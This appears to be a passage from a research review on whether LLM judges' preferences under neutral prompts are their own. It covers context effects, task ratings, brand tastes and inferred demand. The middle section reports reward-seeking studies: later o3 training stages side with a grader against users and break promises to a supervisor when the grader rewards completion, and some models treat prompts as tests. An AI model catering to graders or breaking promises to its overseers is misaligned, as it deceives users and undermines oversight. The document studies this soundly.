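The table grades each preference by whether researchers measured it with a prompt that did not ask for it. "Tested" means that at least one prompt neither named the trait nor clearly hinted at it. "Partly tested" means that the researchers varied the prompt or controlled for another cause, but did not report a result under a clearly neutral prompt. "Untested" means that the only available result comes from a prompt that asks for the trait or something close to it. A preference can be graded "tested" even if it turned out to be absent.

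| Preference | Control | What remained | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger numbers (Blumer and colleagues) | 50 wordings without criteria | 70–79% win rate | Tested |
| Recently popular first names (Blumer and colleagues) | 50 wordings without criteria | 65–75% win rate | Tested |
| Softer-sounding first names (Blumer and colleagues) | 50 wordings without criteria | 53–62%, with 58% from one random ranking | Tested, but weak |
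| GPT-4o's preference for the name "GPT" (Lehr and colleagues) | No identity line | 51–53%, no clear preference | Tested, and absent |
| A judge's own medical answers (Ansari and colleagues) | Ranking without criteria | 1.26 places out of eight | Tested with one wording |
| Displayed citations (Zhao and colleagues) | Prompt asking only for the better answer | 85.8% for GPT-5.5, 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, ties allowed | Tested with one wording |
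| A judge's own worse answers (Roytburg and colleagues) | Another model's worse answer in its place | 10.4% of the original measure | Partly tested |
| Style over plot (Jung and colleagues) | Three sets of instructions, all with a request for a better narrative | Style chosen 1.78 times as often as events | Partly tested |
| Padded lists (Zheng and colleagues) | None for the criteria of depth and detail | Unknown | Untested |
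| Surprising essays (Philosophy Bear) | None for the line about surprise | Unknown | Untested |

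## Is an uninstructed preference the model's own?

A model that picks the larger number under dozens of neutral wordings has a preference that the prompts did not instruct. There are three reasons to doubt that this preference is the model's own. A neutral prompt is itself a context, and the model might choose differently in another one. The model may infer what the researcher wants without being told. And an instruction absent from the prompt may have shaped the model during training.

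### If every prompt is a context

The title of Waldek Mastykarz's Microsoft essay, *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026), is the bluntest version of the first doubt. Mastykarz imagines someone who opens an empty chat and asks which framework to use for a web app. The model answers React, a popular tool for building web pages, and the person says that the model prefers React. But when the chat includes a project written with Svelte, a rival tool, the same model recommends Svelte. Mastykarz concludes that an empty chat reveals only a default, which reflects the training data.

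The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. The essay reports no counts, and a programmer who prefers React would also recommend Svelte for a project already written in it, because the project files change which answer is useful. A fairer test would change the setting but leave both options equally suitable.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, come closer to such a test. They had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which country has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. They asked each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. For each model and trait, they tested whether two settings produced different choices, and 37% of these tests found a significant difference. On Llama 3.3 70B, they also tried rewording the question, which made a significant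 difference in 10% of tests, and changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is and made a significant difference in 5%. These percentages don't measure how large the differences were.

When asked the bare question, all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across the five settings, and their reasoning was formal and hedged. A researcher who asks only bare questions may therefore be sampling one end of a model's range rather than its midpoint.

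A second experiment by Trhlik and colleagues provides the best evidence for a reply. The models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths prevented and nuclear war, and the researchers fitted a score to each outcome in each setting. Rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order hardly changed, but on average 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

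Exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this variation could be an artefact, because a ratio of two scores becomes erratic when either score is near zero. But a few of the reversals affect the results that attract attention. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog setting and for none in the other three settings.

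So the objection is right about some preferences and largely wrong about others, and a researcher can measure which is which. Let b_c be the log-odds that a judge picks the text with the trait in context c, and write

b_c = b̄ + d_c

where b̄ is the average over a class of contexts and d_c is how far context c departs from it. In an invented example, one judge has a b̄ of 0.9 (a win rate of about 71%) and its d_c values have a standard deviation of 0.3. If they follow a normal distribution, the preference reverses in about one context in 700. Another judge has a b̄ of 0.2 (55%) and a standard deviation of 0.6, and its preference reverses in 37% of contexts. Both judges have an average preference for the trait, but only the first can be said to favour it without naming the context.

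*Mind the Gap* (2026) measures how models rank 16 values. It uses five symmetrically worded templates, which sample some of the variation in d_c. It also removes nearly all randomness from the models' output and takes the stable rankings as evidence of "genuine model propensities". However, a model with no randomness gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, even if the prompt has distorted that answer.

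An average over contexts can also hide a more complicated structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews earlier findings that judges' choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No single ranking fits such choices. If several orderings predict a model's choices better than one does, as the title claims, the average may blend rankings that each hold in some contexts.

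### Which task would the model rather do?

The best-known test of what a model prefers to work on is in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that accompanied the model's release. Anthropic showed the model pairs of tasks, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and calculated a rating for each task from 75 rounds of choices. Options such as "Do nothing" were the baseline. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% rated below that baseline, compared with 7.9% of the positive-impact tasks. The model slightly preferred easier tasks and showed no consistent preference between topics.

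A small replication on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used ten of Anthropic's tasks, the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Each comparison came in five wordings and two response formats. In one format, the model answered freely and a second model identified which task, if any, it had chosen. In the other, the model had to return one of the two options as structured data.

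For both models and both formats, every task stayed on the same side of the "Do nothing" baseline. The strength of the preferences was less stable. For some tasks, the confidence intervals for the ratings in the two formats didn't overlap, perhaps because a free answer gives the model room to reason. Free answers also let the models refuse, which they often did when both tasks were unpleasant, so the ratings of the least popular tasks were imprecise.

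The replication then offered sequences of two tasks, using only the structured format. A sequence's rating roughly followed the sum of its two tasks' ratings, as it should if the ratings measure something like how much the model wants to do each task. But Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing and sequences of those same tasks below it.

Staying on the same side of the baseline was an easy standard to meet here because the ten tasks came from the two ends of Anthropic's list. The low end includes designing a lethal virus and denying the Holocaust. A replication with tasks from the middle of the list would better show how much ordinary preferences depend on format.

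Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested milder preferences among 72 entities that people might donate to. Five models chose between every pair. They also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two methods agreed closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to, and the models' advice closely matched their preferences (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

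No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, but the pairwise donation prompt described the decision as subjective. Slama and colleagues note that this may have given the models implicit permission to use their preferences. Choosing the better entity is also similar to choosing where to donate. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that a preference measured in one conversation disappears in the next.

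### If the judge guesses what is wanted

In one free answer in the replication, Haiku refused to choose between two harmful tasks and described them as requests designed to test it. A model that can recognise a test may also have expectations about which answer the tester wants, and deleting the instruction from the prompt wouldn't remove them.

Training can arguably strengthen this habit. A model's training data includes material about AI training and evaluation, including how graders score answers. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers and training reinforces the high-scoring ones. The model can use what it learned from that material to infer what the grader is probably checking. Because no grader is perfect, an answer aimed at the grader will sometimes outscore an honest attempt at the task, and training then reinforces the guessing along with the answer. This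 can happen even if the model has no initial preference for high scores. Orne's volunteers also guessed what the experimenter hoped to find, but they hadn't been trained on thousands of earlier experiments that rewarded good guesses.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they had to change that belief. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt might not change it, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 was told that a grader and users wanted different things, took this for a test, and wrote the code the way the users wanted.

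So they trained the belief in. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in a fictional world, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy got the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted and never showed a model complying. With R for how often a copy used style f, G for the grader and D for the opposing party, the measure is

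Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − logit R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The opposing party is meant to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured one style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to that style.

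The researchers applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

Another experiment tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise and fail the task or break it and succeed. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty, while others swapped these preferences.

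| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty in this test depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. The evidence comes from a single training run and mainly from short coding tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please one particular party, and the method usually identified that party correctly.

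Højmark and colleagues didn't test judges. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model that caters to graders when it writes code may not do so when it compares two passages. Released judges have also had safety training, which these versions of o3 lacked. But the finding still applies to judges in one respect: a belief about a grader can decide a model's behaviour even when the prompt doesn't mention the grader. The absence of an instruction therefore doesn't show that a judge isn't trying to please someone.

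However, inferred demand can explain a preference for ornate prose only if the judge also guesses that the researcher wants ornate prose. A matched pair makes the subject of the study fairly obvious, since the passages differ in little besides style, but it doesn't show which style the researcher hopes for. The judge would have to infer this from a general idea of what graders reward, which could just as well favour plain prose.

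We can also test this explanation. If a judge picks ornate prose because it expects approval, its choices should shift when its beliefs about the approver change. De Quidt and colleagues pushed people in both directions, and the easy version of the test does the same to the judge by describing a reader who hopes for ornate passages or one who hopes for plain ones. A large shift would show that such expectations can influence the judge, but not that they did so under the neutral prompt. A small shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge may not have believed the description. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work, Højmark and colleagues warn that models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. But they also describe a late version of o3 that did respond to one. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray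 block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

Training two copies of the judge to hold opposite beliefs would be a stronger test. It would take far more resources, and it would be valid only if the training changed nothing else about the judge.

### If the instruction came earlier

Developers often use a judge to label training data. Suppose the judge prompt says to reward ornate prose, the judge marks the ornate answer as the better one in thousands of pairs, and a new model trains on those labels. The new model may then prefer ornate prose under a perfectly neutral prompt. As a rough simplification,

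b_after = b_before + k · (b_judge + g)

where b_before and b_after are the new model's preference before and after training, b_judge is the judge's own preference, g is the effect of the instruction the judge received, and k is how strongly training passes the labels on. A researcher who tests the new model measures only b_after. The four-prompt design can't isolate g here, because the instruction was in a different model's prompt, perhaps a year earlier.

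The trait needn't even be visible in the data. Magistrali and colleagues passed on a love of cats through lists of numbers. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) reports something that may be similar in ordinary training, based on asking 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 categories, including browsers (Firefox rather than Chrome) and airlines (Singapore Airlines rather than Delta).

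Nothing in these questions favours Brooks, so by the definition used here the preference is emergent. To find out where it came from, Parikh used three openly documented models whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining comes first and teaches a model to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to answer requests, DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning comes last. Parikh gave each copy short lists of brands in both orders and calculated the probability that it would pick each brand.

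For Tulu 3 8B, the share going to the commonly picked brand rather than the commonly named one was 54% after pretraining, 58% after fine-tuning, 69% after DPO and 68% at the end of training. In the other two models, DPO raised the share by 24 and 16 percentage points. Yet the DPO data contained almost no brands. Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs for the OLMo 3 models for relevant recommendations and found the picked brand in the better answer three times and in the worse one once. Preferences also changed on questions unrelated to brands. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% after pretraining to 67% after DPO, while that of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

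Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the judges that decided which answers were better. For Tulu 3 that judge was GPT-4o, and DPO moved Tulu's picks 8 points (interval 2 to 14) toward the brands GPT-4o recommends. This is suggestive, but Parikh queried a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. A comparable test on the OLMo models, which had no single judge, found no clear movement toward the recommendations of the model that wrote many of the preferred answers in their training data.

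The same confound also applies to GPT-4o's ratings, because Parikh didn't vary the instructions it was given. If GPT-4o did pass on a preference for specialist brands, that preference could have been its own or a side effect of the criteria it was told to apply. An experiment could separate these possibilities by relabelling the same pairs under a neutral prompt, training a second model on the new labels and comparing it with the first.

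The tracing doesn't point to DPO alone either. Given the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", Tulu's pretrained version continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, so it already associated Firefox with browser advice before any judge was involved. When Parikh had OLMo 3 7B write out its picks, instead of inferring them from its probabilities, the picks barely changed at DPO and shifted only at the last stage.

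A preference can have a traceable cause and still belong to whoever has it. Many of people's own tastes come from parents and teachers. The preference for Brooks is still emergent, but that doesn't mean nobody ever asked for it.

A preference's origin affects how strongly agreement between judges counts as evidence. If several models learned from the same judge, or from models that did, their shared preference is closer to one observation than to several. Judges from different developers are less independent than they appear when those developers train on one another's output. The convergence of 102 models on Brooks is therefore weak evidence that Brooks is especially good.

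### Behaviour, disposition and values

The safest claim after a neutral-prompt experiment is about how the judge behaves in a class of contexts. For example, a researcher might report that a judge picks the ornate passage in 58% of pairs across five neutral wordings, when both passages are short fiction. None of the three objections undermines this claim, provided that the researcher sampled contexts from the class and names the class. The claim holds even if inferred demand or earlier training explains the 58%.

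If we say the judge is disposed to favour ornate prose, we are predicting what it will do in untested situations. This prediction needs evidence that the preference carries over to other tasks, such as the match between the models' preferences and their donation advice. It also depends on why the judge favours ornate prose. A judge that favours it for its own sake may behave identically in the experiment to one that predicts graders will reward it, but the second will switch to plain prose once it predicts that graders will reward that instead. Both judges have a disposition, but describing the second judge's as a taste for ornate prose would lead to wrong predictions.

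Claims about what a model values need still more evidence. If a model valued an outcome, we would expect that outcome to affect how it acts even when nobody has asked it to choose. Slama and colleagues tested this by telling models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular entity. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, with the larger difference being 0.6 percentage points (89.5% against 88.9%). One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed no pattern. On longer tasks that required tools, no model did significantly better for entities it preferred, although the samples were too small to detect a slight effect.

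The researchers think these preferences are probably associations learned from training data rather than goals the models pursue. They also allow that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on effort, in which case the reading test would miss values the models do have. Anthropic likewise writes that it is not confident its task ratings offer meaningful insight into Claude's welfare or moral status. A win rate under a neutral prompt is weaker evidence than either study had, because it records only which text the judge picked when asked to pick one.
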